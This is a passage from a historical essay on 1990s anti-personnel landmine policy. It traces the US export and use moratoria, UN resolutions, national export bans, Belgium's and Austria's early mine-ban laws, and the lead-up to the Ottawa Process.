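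While the moratorium was in force, the United States would have had to change the law to send mines to an ally. By the time President Biden approved anti-personnel mines for Ukraine in 2024, section 1365 no longer prohibited such transfers.

### From exports to use

Supporters of the export moratorium intended it as a first step. A 1994 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives would have stopped the government from buying or producing anti-personnel mines for a year, but it never became law. On 16 June 1995, Leahy introduced the Landmine Use Moratorium Act, a bill to stop American forces from using the mines for one year.

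His case for it appears in the Congressional Record (1995). He said American troops did not use mines against civilians as others routinely did, but "without U.S. leadership nothing significant will be done to stop it". He cited the export moratorium and the moratorium on nuclear tests as cases where other countries had followed an American lead. His bill also put some pressure on countries that did not follow, by barring American arms sales to any government that exported anti-personnel mines.

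By late July, 37 Democrats and eight Republicans had co-sponsored the measure, among them several decorated veterans. George C. Wilson, a columnist for the *Navy Times*, thought the case for it was overwhelming but predicted that the House would reject it until the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, supported it. The Senate passed it as an amendment in August by 67 votes to 27, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate OKs 1-Year Ban on Land Mines*. It became law without the Joint Chiefs' support, as section 580 of Public Law 104-107, the foreign aid spending act that President Clinton signed on 12 February 1996. The same act renewed the export ban for a year.

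The moratorium on use was due to start on 12 February 1999. The exceptions for borders, demilitarised zones and Claymores left the armed services a good deal, but the Pentagon still had several objections, which the Congressional Research Service sets out:

- Three of the main systems for scattering mines carried anti-personnel and anti-vehicle mines in the same container. A ban on the first kind would therefore ground the second kind too, costing the services two thirds of their scatterable anti-vehicle capability, including everything that aircraft dropped.
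- The Joint Chiefs reported in September 1997 that American casualties could rise by 15 to 35 percent, depending on the theatre of war.
- In May 1998 Defense Secretary William Cohen and General Hugh Shelton, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that substitutes were unlikely before 2003. They estimated that Korea alone would need 17,000 more troops in the meantime.
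- Special forces worried about losing a small mine that they drop behind them when an enemy is chasing them.

The point about mixed containers is the strongest, because it follows from how the weapons were built. The casualty estimate is harder to judge because it was based on the Joint Chiefs' war plans, so the report was secret and outsiders could not check its assumptions. The Korean figure presumably refers to mines that American forces planned to scatter south of the demilitarised zone after an invasion, since section 580 exempted demilitarised zones.

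Retired officers disagreed about whether to give up the mines. Norman Schwarzkopf, who had commanded coalition forces in the Gulf War, and David Jones, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs, signed a 1996 open letter urging Clinton to do so. General Alfred Gray, a former commandant of the Marine Corps, had said that American mines killed more Americans than they did anyone else. In September 1997, however, 24 retired generals and admirals wrote to Clinton to oppose signing the new treaty.

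Leahy sought a permanent law before the temporary one had begun. In June 1997, he and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska, introduced a bill to end funds for new deployments of anti-personnel mines from January 2000, with a waiver for Korea. Salon (1997) counted 60 co-sponsors in the Senate, a majority, and 145 in the House. In July, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, every service chief and every regional and functional commander signed a letter opposing the bill. More than a year later, the bills were still in committee.

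The administration wanted section 580 repealed. Leklem (1998), in *U.S. Pledges to Sign APL Ban; Lists Conditions to Be Met First*, describes the resulting deal. On 15 May 1998 Samuel Berger, Clinton's national security adviser, wrote to Leahy that the United States would sign the Mine Ban Treaty by 2006 if it could develop "suitable alternatives" to anti-personnel mines and to the mixed systems. In return, Leahy agreed to support repeal. He said that a commitment to sign mattered more than whether the United States stopped using mines for a year, and that he no longer doubted it would sign.

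Clinton signed the repeal of the moratorium on use on 17 October 1998, as part of the defence authorization act for the following year. In his signing statement, printed in the Public Papers of the Presidents (1998), he welcomed the repeal and said he had asked for it. The moratorium never took effect.

Leahy had given up a moratorium that was already law for a conditional promise, and in 2004 the Bush administration dropped the goal of joining the treaty. He may not have given up much, because he might have lost the vote on repeal and got nothing in return. The Pentagon and the White House both wanted to end the moratorium, the House had already tried to make it depend on a certificate from the defence secretary, and it was not due to begin for another four months.

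### Why exports were easier to give up

In 1996, Congress passed a moratorium on the use of landmines, which the Senate had supported by a wide margin. The same law, Public Law 104-107, also extended the ban on exports. Congress renewed the export ban four more times but repealed the moratorium on use before it took effect.

The most obvious difference is that only the ban on use would have changed how American forces fought, and the officers responsible for their war plans said in writing that Americans would die as a result. Few members of Congress want to overrule the chiefs on such a question. Timing mattered too. In 1995 a senator could vote for the ban without any immediate effect, because it would not start until February 1999, more than three years later. Its consequences became a pressing concern only as that date approached.

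Public pressure does not explain the Senate's unanimity on exports. An Oregon newspaper piece that Leahy had reprinted in the Congressional Record put support for an export moratorium at 57 percent of Americans in 1995, a majority but not an overwhelming one. A renewable national law also left the United States in control of its export policy, because Congress could end the moratorium at any time. In July 1998 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee sought an assurance that export moratoria in other treaties would be no stricter than the amended CCW protocol, even though the United States was already under a stricter moratorium of its own.

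Industry also had little to lose from the moratorium. The licences and government sales listed in section 1365 come to about $270,000 a year. Had the Pentagon kept selling at the higher ten-year rate and the same average price of $64 a mine, the annual total would still have been under $1 million. Manufacturers earned far more from sales to the Pentagon, which the moratorium did not affect. Alliant Techsystems, a Minnesota company and apparently the largest contractor, won $336 million in Pentagon contracts for anti-personnel and anti-vehicle mines between 1985 and 1995, or roughly $30 million a year.

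Human Rights Watch identified 47 American companies that had helped to make anti-personnel mines or their delivery systems. No single company built a mine from start to finish, many supplied only small electronic parts, and mines did not appear to be a significant share of any company's income. After campaigners approached them, 17 companies, starting with Motorola in 1996, promised not to take part in future production. Seventeen others, including General Electric and Alliant, declined. The government banned production only in 2014, through a presidential policy described by Landmine Monitor, but Human Rights Watch's *Production of Antipersonnel Mines* reported in 2000 that the country had made no anti-personnel mines since 1996 and that the armed services had no plans for more.

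Companies may have lost more in potential sales. American diplomats were promoting an international control regime that would restrict long-lived mines and tolerate self-destructing ones, which few other countries could make. Such a regime would have given American firms a favoured product and little competition. *Defense News* reported in July 1995 that the government would allow exports of some of these advanced mines if the moratorium ran out in 1996. But section 1365 also covered self-destructing mines, so each renewal kept American firms out of that market. How large the market would have been is unknown.

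Human Rights Watch reported in 2005 that almost nobody had exported anti-personnel mines since the mid-1990s, which one country's moratorium could not have brought about by itself. The usual objection to acting alone is that other suppliers will take the business. Forecast International, a market research firm, wrongly predicted in March 1996 that foreign manufacturers would meet whatever demand American and European exporters left unfilled. It expected China to be the largest producer.

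## Export moratoria spread, 1993–1996

The American moratorium could do little by itself, because at least 44 countries had made anti-personnel mines, in more than 300 types, according to the bill that Leahy introduced in the U.S. Senate in July 1993. Leahy wrote in the Congressional Record's *The Conventional Weapons Review Conference* (1995) that the sole goal of his 1992 amendment was to challenge other countries to join in. By July 1993, France had announced an end to its exports and the European Parliament had called for a five-year moratorium. That autumn the United States took the idea to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The Assembly's disarmament resolutions are recommendations, so governments could support one without changing their laws.

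### From a moratorium to a treaty

The American delegation introduced its draft on 11 November 1993 in the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament. The committee's report, the United Nations' *General and complete disarmament* (1993), lists 66 sponsors, including France, Israel, Afghanistan, Cambodia and Mozambique, but not Britain, Germany, Italy, Russia or China. The committee adopted the draft without a vote a week later, and the Assembly adopted it by consensus on 16 December as resolution 48/75 K.

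In its resolution, the United Nations General Assembly called on states to agree to a moratorium on exporting mines "that pose grave dangers to civilian populations" and urged them to put it into effect. It did not suggest how long the moratorium should last or define which mines posed grave dangers. The American law had no such qualification and also covered self-destructing mines, so the United States was asking other countries for less than it had done itself.

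The vague wording made it easier for governments to agree. In January 1994 Douglas Hogg, a British minister, explained to Parliament why his government supported the resolution (Hansard, 1994). He said that mines used in line with the CCW's mine protocol posed no grave danger to civilians, particularly if they destroyed or neutralised themselves. By this interpretation, Britain could keep selling self-destructing mines and still comply with the resolution.

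President Clinton went beyond export moratoria in his address to the Assembly on 26 September 1994, calling for the "eventual elimination" of anti-personnel mines. Britain, Germany, Italy and South Africa were now among the sponsors of the new draft, the United Nations' *Moratorium on the export of anti-personnel land-mines*. The Assembly adopted it on 15 December as resolution 49/75 D, which appears in the United Nations' *General and complete disarmament* (1994). The resolution urged states without a moratorium to declare one "at the earliest possible date" and encouraged efforts to solve the problems caused by mines, "with a view to their eventual elimination".

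The Assembly's commitment to eliminating mines was weak. The preamble linked progress towards elimination to the development of "viable and humane alternatives", which was also the Pentagon's condition for giving up mines. Another paragraph described the CCW as the authoritative instrument on the "responsible use" of mines, which implied that armies would go on using them.

A year later, in resolution 50/70 O of 12 December 1995, the Assembly treated the eventual elimination of anti-personnel mines as a settled goal, recalling that the 1994 resolution had "established" it "as a goal of the international community". The 1994 text had only encouraged efforts in that direction. The Assembly also asked for "immediate" efforts and for states to work urgently on alternatives.

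It adopted this resolution by consensus too, but states could not agree on binding rules. Two months earlier, a conference in Vienna to review the CCW had broken up without tightening the mine protocol. New Zealand's delegate regretted that the conference had not adopted even import and export restrictions as an interim step (United Nations, 1995).

The 1996 resolution went much further. Madeleine Albright, the American ambassador to the UN, introduced it on 4 November with Leahy seated in her delegation. In the meeting record from the United Nations (1996), she described a quick move from "tentative and largely unilateral steps" to a proposed global ban. The United Nations' draft, *An international agreement to ban anti-personnel landmines* (1996), listed 84 sponsors and urged states "to pursue vigorously" a legally binding agreement against the use, stockpiling, production and transfer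 of the mines. It called for moratoria as an interim measure and extended them to use as well as transfer.

The Assembly adopted it on 10 December as resolution 51/45 S, by 155 votes to none. According to the United Nations (1996) press release, ten states abstained: Belarus, China, Cuba, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, South Korea, Syria and Turkey. South Korea had already announced an export moratorium, Russia had a partial one, and Israel had co-sponsored the 1993 resolution. These three governments were willing to restrict or discourage sales, but not to endorse a treaty that would take away their own mines.

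### Who stopped exporting, and what they stopped

The Assembly noted "several" national moratoria in 1993 and "more than twenty-five" in 1995. In September 1995, Leahy put the number of countries that had halted all or most exports at 28. These totals combine different kinds of measures. The ICRC's *Moratoria on exports of antipersonnel mines as of March 1996* (1996) separated comprehensive moratoria from limited ones. The table below uses the same division and adds governments' own statements. It leaves out Belgium, whose 1995 law banned use and production as well as trade.

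| State or group | Kind | Start and duration | What it covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Full | October 1992, for one year; later extended | All anti-personnel mines |
| France | Full | Announced by July 1993 | All sales, transfers and exports |
| Italy | Full | 29 September 1994, until new international rules took effect | All transfers |
| South Africa | Full | Late 1995, permanent | All exports and sales |
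| South Korea | Full | Announced December 1995 | All exports |
| Czech Republic, Slovakia | Full | In force by March 1996 | All exports |
| European Union, second measure | Full | 1 October 1996 | All exports, to any destination |
| Croatia | Full | In force by November 1996 | Transfer, use, production and stockpiling |
| Austria | Limited | October 1994 | Exports to states outside the CCW's mine protocol |
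| United Kingdom | Limited | In force by June 1995, when ministers had recently extended it | Not all mines; ministers defended self-destructing types |
| European Union, first measure | Limited | 12 May 1995, indefinite | Undetectable and non-self-destructing mines; all mines to states outside the CCW |
| Russia | Limited | In force by March 1996, for three years | Non-self-destructing mines |

The EU acted through a "joint action", a decision under its common foreign policy that committed every member state. Such decisions normally needed unanimity, so the first one probably went only as far as the most reluctant members would accept. France and Italy had already gone further on their own.

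Although described as "limited", the 1995 joint action barred European sales of any anti-personnel mine, self-destructing or not, to states outside the CCW. Only 57 states belonged to the CCW at the end of that year, so the ban covered more than two thirds of the world's countries. As the ICRC described it, the Russian moratorium had no equivalent rule, so Russian manufacturers could still sell self-destructing mines to anyone.

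Government statements provide some direct evidence that the American initiative at the UN influenced these decisions. In the United Nations' *Moratorium on the export of anti-personnel land-mines* (1994), Italy stated that it had undertaken to stop sales "in application of" resolution 48/75 K. In the United Nations' *An international agreement to ban anti-personnel landmines* (1997), EU governments likewise described their joint action as a response to the Assembly's resolutions. According to a United Nations record, Italy's representative later told the Security Council that Leahy had come to New York "so many times" to persuade ambassadors to act.

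Governments also had a reason to credit the resolution, since it let them present a national decision as compliance with the UN's wishes. France had halted exports before the Assembly voted. Italy had authorised none since November 1993, the month the committee approved the draft, but announced its formal moratorium only ten months later. The Italian Senate had pressed the government on the subject in August 1994, so domestic politics also played a part.

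### The British and American plan for a control regime

Clinton's speech of September 1994 came with a more modest proposal for an international control regime that would restrict the export, production and stockpiling of mines, with long-lived mines as the main target. A White House (1994) fact sheet describes the regime as a "first step" towards elimination. Britain worked on the plan with the United States. In June 1995 David Davis, a Foreign Office minister, announced that the two governments had agreed on proposals, which European and other countries would discuss in Budapest at the end of the month (Hansard, 1995).

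Leahy summarised the reasoning as being that armies would rely less on long-lived mines if self-destructing ones were easier to obtain. The plan therefore conflicted with the full American moratorium on exports. It also explains why the distinction between full and limited moratoria mattered, since a limited one could lead towards a permanent trade in approved mines, while a full one was easier to turn into a ban.

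The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Amended Mines Protocol* (1998) sets out at length the case for treating self-destructing mines differently from long-lived ones. The committee's majority argued that long-lived mines caused the humanitarian problem and that American self-destructing mines had not contributed to it. Most of the self-destructing mines in the American inventory were set to last only four hours. Of 32,000 tested, one self-destructed late, by an hour. The committee believed there would be little or no mine problem if every country had kept to such standards for the previous 30 years.

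Like Blagden, Leahy objected that a self-destructing mine is as indiscriminate as any other until it expires. He also had objections to the plan itself:

- It did not require any government to reduce its stock of long-lived mines. Tens of millions already existed, and few states would destroy them only to pay for more expensive replacements.
- It set no limit on the number of self-destructing mines an army could use. If troops scattered them by the tens of thousands, even a failure rate of 2 or 3 percent would leave a lasting danger.
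- Accepting some mines as legitimate would make it difficult, if not impossible, to build support for a total ban.

The committee's test results are impressive, but the failures reported in Kuwait after the Gulf War suggest that the mines performed much worse in battle than in trials. Leahy's point about existing stocks does not depend on reliability. Restricting new long-lived mines could still have reduced future supply, but only if poorer states dropped their objection to a rule that favoured the few makers of self-destructing mines.

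Some of the plan's principles became law in another form, through an amended mine protocol that states adopted on 3 May 1996 at the resumed CCW review conference. Unless troops mark and monitor the area to keep civilians out, at least 90 percent of their anti-personnel mines must self-destruct within 30 days, and 99.9 percent must have self-destructed or self-deactivated within 120 days. If 10,000 scattered mines just met this standard, up to 1,000 could still be live after 30 days and 10 after 120 days. The protocol also bars its members from transferring mines to governments that have not accepted its rules, and from transferring undetectable anti-personnel mines to anyone.

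By November the United States had changed its public position. Albright told the First Committee that experience showed the misuse of mines "cannot effectively be regulated or controlled" and that it had to stop. This contradicted the premise of the control regime her government had promoted two years before. She acknowledged, however, that the United States still had security concerns about borders and demilitarised zones.

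### What happened to the trade

Nobody kept a worldwide count of mine exports. The UN Register of Conventional Arms, to which governments report their imports and exports, covered tanks, warships, aircraft and other large weapons but not mines. Any comparison of trade before and after the moratoria therefore relies on a few national records, deminers' findings, and governments' statements about themselves.

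The American record supports the objection that states were giving up a trade they had already largely abandoned. Government sales averaged about 10,900 mines a year in the decade to 1993, compared with more than 200,000 a year in sales and aid since 1969. Some other countries had even less trade to give up. Panama reported to the UN in 1997 that it did not import, export, make, use or stockpile anti-personnel mines, and Austria destroyed the last of its stock in 1995.

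Italy is the best evidence that a moratorium stopped an active trade. Its foreign minister, Antonio Martino, told the Assembly in 1994 that the moratorium "imposes an economic cost" which Italy was willing to pay. He gave no figure, and ministers often present their decisions as sacrifices. But Italy had needed to stop authorising exports less than a year earlier, so the trade may not have died out by itself.

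After the mid-1990s, the trade also stopped in countries that never joined the Mine Ban Treaty. Human Rights Watch had found by 2005 that there had been almost no exports for about a decade. In November 2000, Canada's delegate told the Assembly, citing Landmine Monitor, that all but one of the 34 countries known to have exported anti-personnel mines had formally stated that they had stopped (United Nations, 2000). The United States, Russia and China had all been exporters, so at least two of the three must have made such a statement.

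A government's statement about its exports is weaker evidence than an inspection. Cuba, for example, had declared no moratorium and maintained that it had never exported mines, yet Human Rights Watch recorded Cuban types of mine in Nicaragua and Angola. Cuban troops had fought in Angola and could have laid the mines there themselves, so finding a mine in a country is weak evidence of who sold it. Secret transfers could have escaped notice elsewhere too, but a large commercial trade would have been harder to hide because many deminers and researchers were looking for it.

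The treaty cannot explain why sales fell in the mid-1990s, since it did not open for signature until December 1997 and never bound the largest outside producers. The moratoria and weak demand both fit the timing better. Leahy described the world's arsenals as "overflowing", and dozens of countries could make their own mines cheaply. The American figures also show that at least one large supplier had cut back years before any moratorium. The moratoria probably did more to stop new suppliers from replacing old ones than to end a thriving business. By making exports disreputable, they may also have discouraged states such as China from taking over the market, as Forecast International had expected.

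The export moratoria had no visible effect on the supply of mines to armies already at war. Leahy reported in September 1995 that manufacturers had produced an estimated 5 to 10 million new mines in the previous year, and that forces had used millions in Chechnya, Bosnia, Cambodia and elsewhere. The moratoria did not cover mines that a country made for its own army or had bought years earlier.

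## Belgium's 1995 law and other early national bans

In March 1995 Belgium went beyond an export moratorium and passed a law banning anti-personnel mines, including for its own army.

Belgium had once been a large supplier of anti-personnel mines. Poudreries Réunies de Belgique (PRB) made six types, according to Landmine Monitor's *Belgium Mine Ban Policy*, and Belgian mines have been found in at least eight countries, including Angola, Iraq and Rwanda. But PRB ran into financial trouble in the 1980s and went bankrupt, and mine production ended in 1990 at the latest. The government suspended exports in June 1993. The 1995 law therefore cost Belgian industry almost nothing and mainly affected the army, which still had several hundred thousand mines.

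### The bill and its sponsors

Two senators, the Socialist Roger Lallemand and the Green Martine Dardenne, introduced the bill on 10 March 1994. Seven others from government and opposition parties signed it, including a former defence minister, François-Xavier de Donnea. In *Proposition de loi relative aux mines anti-personnel et pièges ou dispositifs*, Lallemand and Dardenne (1994) argued that the CCW's rules on mines would be hard to apply because nobody could effectively monitor the states that used mines. They hoped a Belgian ban would influence the CCW's 1995 review conference.

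The Belgian network of the ICBL formed in 1993, two years before the law, and the Belgian branch of Handicap International, a charity that works with mine victims, came to coordinate it. Human Rights Watch's *Europe/Central Asia*, a chapter of the first Landmine Monitor report, gives the network most of the credit for the change in Belgian policy. Handicap International helped prepare that report, so this is partly the campaign's view of its own success. However, a Christian Democrat on the parliamentary committee that examined the bill also singled out the non-governmental organisations for their determination.

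Rather than write a separate act, the sponsors amended a weapons law of 1933. The version that the Senate passed on 19 January 1995, printed in the Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Wetsontwerp betreffende anti-personenmijnen, valstrikmijnen en soortgelijke mechanismen* (1995), has three articles:

- Article 1 put anti-personnel mines and booby traps on the list of prohibited weapons, next to daggers, sword-canes and folding rifles. Nobody could then make, repair, sell, import or transport them, and under a 1991 law on the arms trade nobody could export them either.
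- Article 2 closed off the exemptions that the 1933 law allowed for some prohibited weapons. It also defined a mine as any device placed on, under or near a surface and "designed or adapted" to explode through the presence, proximity or contact of a person.
- Article 3 dealt with the army, because the 1933 law did not apply to weapons ordered by the state. It forbade public authorities to use, acquire or supply mines for five years, except to train clearance specialists. The cabinet could renew the ban for another five years by royal decree.

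The sponsors meant the word "adapted" to cover anti-tank mines reset to explode under a person's weight and submunitions deliberately set to lie on the ground and act as mines. Ordinary cluster munitions remained legal in Belgium until 2006.

Belgium's 1995 law banned mines with no time limit for companies and private persons, but for the army the ban was a renewable moratorium. The law did not mention the mines already in army depots.

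### The defence ministry's objections

Leo Delcroix, the defence minister when the Senate took up the bill, accepted serious restrictions on mines but opposed a total ban. He thought it would isolate Belgium within NATO and prevent it from meeting its obligations to its allies. On 15 February 1995 the ministry repeated its case to the justice committee of the lower house. Coveliers (1995) records three arguments in the committee's report, *Wetsontwerp betreffende anti-personenmijnen, valstrikmijnen en soortgelijke mechanismen*. The first was that mines protected Belgian soldiers. The second was that NATO members should act together, and that President Clinton was recommending self-destructing mines for the time being. The third was that a Belgian law would solve nothing in Cambodia, where armed groups had scattered mines haphazardly, whereas Belgian troops had to mark and record their minefields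 so they could recover the mines later.

The last argument was correct but largely irrelevant, because the sponsors wanted to set an example for other governments. Parliament also had some reason to doubt the first argument, since it heard during the debates that Belgian forces had last used mines in 1951, in the Korean War. The foreign ministry later told Landmine Monitor that, as far as it knew, Belgian troops had not laid mines even in Korea.

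The ministry had asked the Senate for an amendment allowing mines in an emergency. A Senate committee rejected it, partly because it thought the army could already use even a prohibited weapon in a case of force majeure. Hugo Coveliers, the Liberal who wrote the lower house's report, asked for the legal basis of this exception. He objected that a weapon banned in an ordinary war because of the suffering it causes could not become acceptable in a war fought out of necessity. The ministry's representative answered that the principle had been developed by courts and legal scholars and gave the troops a certain guarantee of safety.

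The committee approved the bill unanimously without resolving this, so the two sides read the same law differently. Later that year, one member of parliament wrote that anyone who ordered the use of mines would have to answer for it in court, while some officers still spoke of keeping mines for emergencies.

Members of several parties also disliked the five-year limit, which the ministry defended as a chance to reassess the international situation. The members gave way to save time, because they wanted Belgium to have both a law in force and a vote when the CCW review conference opened in September. Belgium had deposited its ratification of the CCW on 7 February, just in time, since a state became a full member only six months after doing so. The lower house adopted the bill on 2 March, and it became the law of 9 March 1995.

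### The mines in the depots

During the committee's debate, the ministry's representative said that the army would destroy its remaining 140,000 mines. When a Green member replied that the army had 340,000, the representative conceded the point and promised to destroy "more than 100,000" in a first phase.

In October 1995 the defence minister confirmed that the army would keep 120,000 mines, noting that the law did not formally forbid storing them. In *Proposition de loi modifiant la loi du 3 janvier 1933*, the Flemish Socialist Dirk Van der Maelen (1995) called it absurd to claim that training deminers required so many, and said a few thousand would be enough. He wrote that the sponsors of the first law had assumed the army would destroy the rest, as had Handicap International, the Red Cross and the Catholic peace movement Pax Christi, all of which had followed the bill closely. But he admitted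 that the army had found a real gap in the law, and his amendment added storage and sale to the list of forbidden acts.

*Proposition de loi modifiant la loi du 3 janvier 1933* (Cuyt, 1996) reports the defence committee's debate on the amendment in March 1996. The minister said the government had decided, independently of the 1995 law, to destroy two thirds of the stock because of new NATO standards. It was negotiating a joint contract with the Netherlands to destroy 213,000 Belgian and 180,000 Dutch mines by the end of 1997. He accepted that training did not require all of the remaining third, but he wanted parliament to set a deadline for the government's decisions, not the destruction itself, since industrial delays were outside his control. The sponsors insisted on a deadline for the destruction and gave him three years.

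Some members thought Belgium had done enough, and one warned that it would be dangerous to remain an "eternal pioneer" if the rest of the world did not follow. The Flemish Liberals abstained because they thought it naive to give up a weapon that others would not hesitate to use. A Flemish nationalist, by contrast, proposed dropping the five-year limit. The committee rejected that proposal by 11 votes to 1 because Van der Maelen, who had no personal objection to it, feared losing the broad agreement behind his bill. The bill passed in committee by nine votes with three abstentions and became the law of 24 June 1996.

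The Belgian army sent its mines by train and lorry to a plant at Pinnow in eastern Germany, in two shipments of 313,472 and 115,480, and destroyed another 4,489 itself. The total of 433,441 was over 90,000 more than the ministry had told parliament it owned. The contractor charged about $1.08 a mine before tax and transport, a small fraction of the cost of clearing one from the ground. By February 1999 the army had 6,240 mines left for training.

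If the minister was right that 213,000 of these mines would have gone anyway, the amendment accounts for at most the other 220,000 or so. Even that may overstate its effect, because he had not ruled out further reductions. Still, the amendment prevented the army from keeping the 120,000 mines it had publicly planned to retain.

### What the law added

Since Belgium no longer made or exported mines, the law's practical effect was on military conduct, and it took some time to appear. *Proposition de loi modifiant la loi du 3 janvier 1933* (Van Dienderen and Schüttringer, 1999) recounts that Belgian soldiers laid a minefield near Verdun in November 1995, during an exercise of the Eurocorps, a joint force of several European armies. The mines may have been dummies, but Van Dienderen and Schüttringer considered laying them a breach of the law. For an exercise the following year, the chief of the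 army staff put the rules in writing. The ban applied to Belgian units anywhere and to foreign units on Belgian soil, and a Belgian officer commanding a multinational force could not order anyone to lay mines.

In the 1996 debate, the minister said that Belgium had also cited the law to oppose rules of engagement that would have let its troops lay mines on UN and NATO missions. An ordinary policy could have served the same purpose, but allies would have found it easier to ask Belgium to change a policy than to break a criminal law.

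A dispute over whether anti-handling devices were legal continued after both laws passed. Many anti-tank mines carry such a device, which sets the mine off if someone tries to lift or move it. Campaigners considered the devices illegal because a person triggers them. The army acknowledged having some, but considered them part of the anti-tank mine and therefore legal.

Belgium ratified the Mine Ban Treaty in September 1998. The government saw no need for another law to implement it, although the ban as it applied to the army was still due to expire and Belgian law did not include the treaty's prohibition on helping others to use or make mines. Van Dienderen and Schüttringer wanted to correct both faults and to ban anti-tank mines as well. The Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Projet de loi relatif à l'interdiction définitive des mines antipersonnel* (2000) made the ban on anti-personnel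 mines permanent. It became law on 30 March 2000, about when the first five years ended. The measure now remembered as the first comprehensive ban therefore reached that form in stages over five years.

### Austria

Austria's army had destroyed its stockpile of about 116,000 anti-personnel mines by the end of 1995, before the country passed a law banning them. Most were American M14 blast mines. They were outdated, and the army had no plans to replace them. In September 1995, while hosting the CCW review conference in Vienna, Austria formally renounced the production, use and export of anti-personnel mines and called for an immediate total ban.

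The Austrian Red Cross then drafted a law with help from the ICRC. The Austrian society collected 120,000 signatures, put posters in schools and had a short film shown free in cinemas. The federal president, who was also its patron, spoke out for a ban. Human Rights Watch reports that the army wanted to keep anti-tank mines and Claymores, and preferably the option of buying anti-personnel mines. The drafters addressed its concerns about anti-tank mines and Claymores, and the defence minister then supported the bill.

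Austria's parliament passed its landmine ban by a large majority in December 1996, and the law took effect on 1 January 1997. It banned manufacture, trade, transit, use and possession, and even negligent breaches carried up to two years in prison. Unlike the Belgian law of 1995, it covered possession from the start and had no expiry date. It also banned devices that make a mine explode when a metal detector passes over it. The army could keep its Claymores but had to close the socket for the tripwire fuse. An Austrian company went on making Claymores and selling them to NATO members.

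### Other governments that acted before the treaty

Six more countries gave up their mines before the treaty opened for signature, by quite different means:

| Country | Instrument | Scope | The army's stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Decision of parliament, 1995 | Total ban | About 160,000, destroyed by October 1996 |
| Switzerland | Government decision, November 1995; War Material Act, December 1996 | Total ban | Destroyed by early 1999 |
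| Canada | Government moratorium, January 1996 | Production, export and operational use | Last mines destroyed in November 1997 |
| Germany | Defence minister's decision, April 1996 | Use by the armed forces, with no time limit | About 1.7 million, destroyed by the end of 1997 |
| South Africa | Cabinet decision, February 1997 | Use, development, production and stockpiling | Destroyed by October 1997 |
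| Italy | Act of parliament, October 1997 | Use, production, trade and possession | More than 7 million, destroyed by 2002 |

Besides Belgium, only Switzerland and Italy wrote the ban into law before the treaty opened for signature. The Canadian and German decisions were easier to reverse than the Belgian law, but both governments could make them quickly. Neither country kept a large stockpile for long.

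The motives for these bans are harder to establish than their dates. Campaigners were active in all six countries, and in Norway the leading organisation, Norwegian People's Aid, could draw on its experience of clearing mines abroad. International meetings often determined when governments acted. Switzerland acted weeks after the Vienna conference ended, Germany shortly before the CCW talks ended in Geneva, and South Africa days before the ICBL met in Mozambique.

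Italy gave up the most, since its companies had been among the world's leading exporters of mines and its stock was about sixteen times the size of Belgium's. But it had already stopped authorising exports in 1993, and its law came a month after delegates had agreed on the treaty's text. With the law, the government was therefore preparing to join the treaty more than helping to bring it about.

### How the national bans helped the treaty

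National laws had limited influence on the treaty's wording. The Belgian definition of a mine closely resembles the treaty's, but both follow the CCW's mine protocol of 1980. Austria, which wrote the first draft of the treaty, borrowed language from existing treaties wherever it could. However, the Belgian amendment of 1996 anticipated the treaty's basic design, in which a state gives up using, producing, transferring and stockpiling mines, destroys its stocks by a deadline and keeps a few mines for training. Belgium's parliament had added the rule on stockpiles only after seeing what an army could do without such a rule.

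The bans were more useful for committing governments. Austria and Belgium both joined the core group that steered the negotiations, and Human Rights Watch thought Austria's ban at home gave it the credibility to draft the text. Belgium hosted the conference of June 1997 that settled the basis for the final talks. It was also responsible for the treaty's Article 18, which lets a state apply the main obligations before the treaty enters into force. That suited countries that had already stopped using mines. The United Nations' *Letter dated 17 October 1996 from the Permanent Representative of Belgium* (1996) shows that Belgium's ambassador had the UN circulate a summary of the country's two laws to member states.

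A government with a national ban still had to decide where to negotiate a treaty. At the CCW review conference, Belgium supported the EU's common position on the new rules for mines, which was much weaker than its own law. When the conference ended in May 1996, the head of the Belgian delegation still expected to seek a treaty at the Conference on Disarmament, which worked by consensus, and said this would take years. Canada's invitation to Ottawa gave Belgium a faster route.

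Belgium, Norway, Germany, Canada and Italy all belonged to NATO, so their decisions weakened the argument that membership required mines. Delcroix's fear of isolation did not come true. The United States accepted that Belgian law forbade the transit of mines, and told the Belgian government in 1998 that it was not moving any through the country. The five countries' experience is good evidence that an army can train and deploy with allies while refusing to lay mines, but much weaker evidence that it can do without them in a major war, because none of the five had to fight one on its own territory and their strongest ally kept its mines.

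These countries arguably gave up a weapon they did not expect to need. Belgium's neighbours were all friendly, and a Christian Democrat who supported the law argued that the end of the Cold War had changed the military case for mines. South Africa had ended its border wars. South Korea and Israel, which faced hostile armies, kept their mines. The Belgian parliament also limited the army's ban to five years, which left open the option of ending it.

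Germany is a partial exception. Only a few years earlier it had expected to be the main battlefield in a war with the Soviet Union, but by 1996 the Russian army had left its territory. Norway is a clearer exception because it shares a land border with Russia, but the United States stored anti-personnel mines there until 2002 for American troops to use if they came to Norway's defence.

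## The Ottawa Process, 1995–1997

Belgium, Austria and other countries that had given up anti-personnel mines first sought a wider ban through the CCW. France had asked in February 1993 for a conference to review that convention, and government experts prepared for it in four sessions in Geneva. The conference met in Vienna in September and October 1995, then in Geneva in January 1996 and again from 22 April to 3 May. It tightened the rules on mines but did not ban them. On the last day, Canada invited governments that wanted a ban to meet in Ottawa. Nineteen months later, 122 states signed a treaty banning anti-personnel mines.

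### The CCW review conference

In Vienna, ban supporters proposed prohibiting the use, development, manufacture, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines. UN Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali endorsed a total ban in a video message. He acknowledged that the conference was unlikely to adopt one and asked it for at least an export moratorium.

Much of the bargaining was about technical limits. Leahy described the proposals in the Congressional Record as the conference opened. Governments proposed lifespans for self-destructing mines ranging from 2 to 365 days. Russia wanted to waive the rules on self-destruction and marking wherever enemy action made it impossible to follow them, which Leahy thought would leave the rules almost worthless. The Congressional Research Service noted that states with stocks of undetectable mines, or of scatterable mines below the new standards, faced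 considerable expense to convert them.

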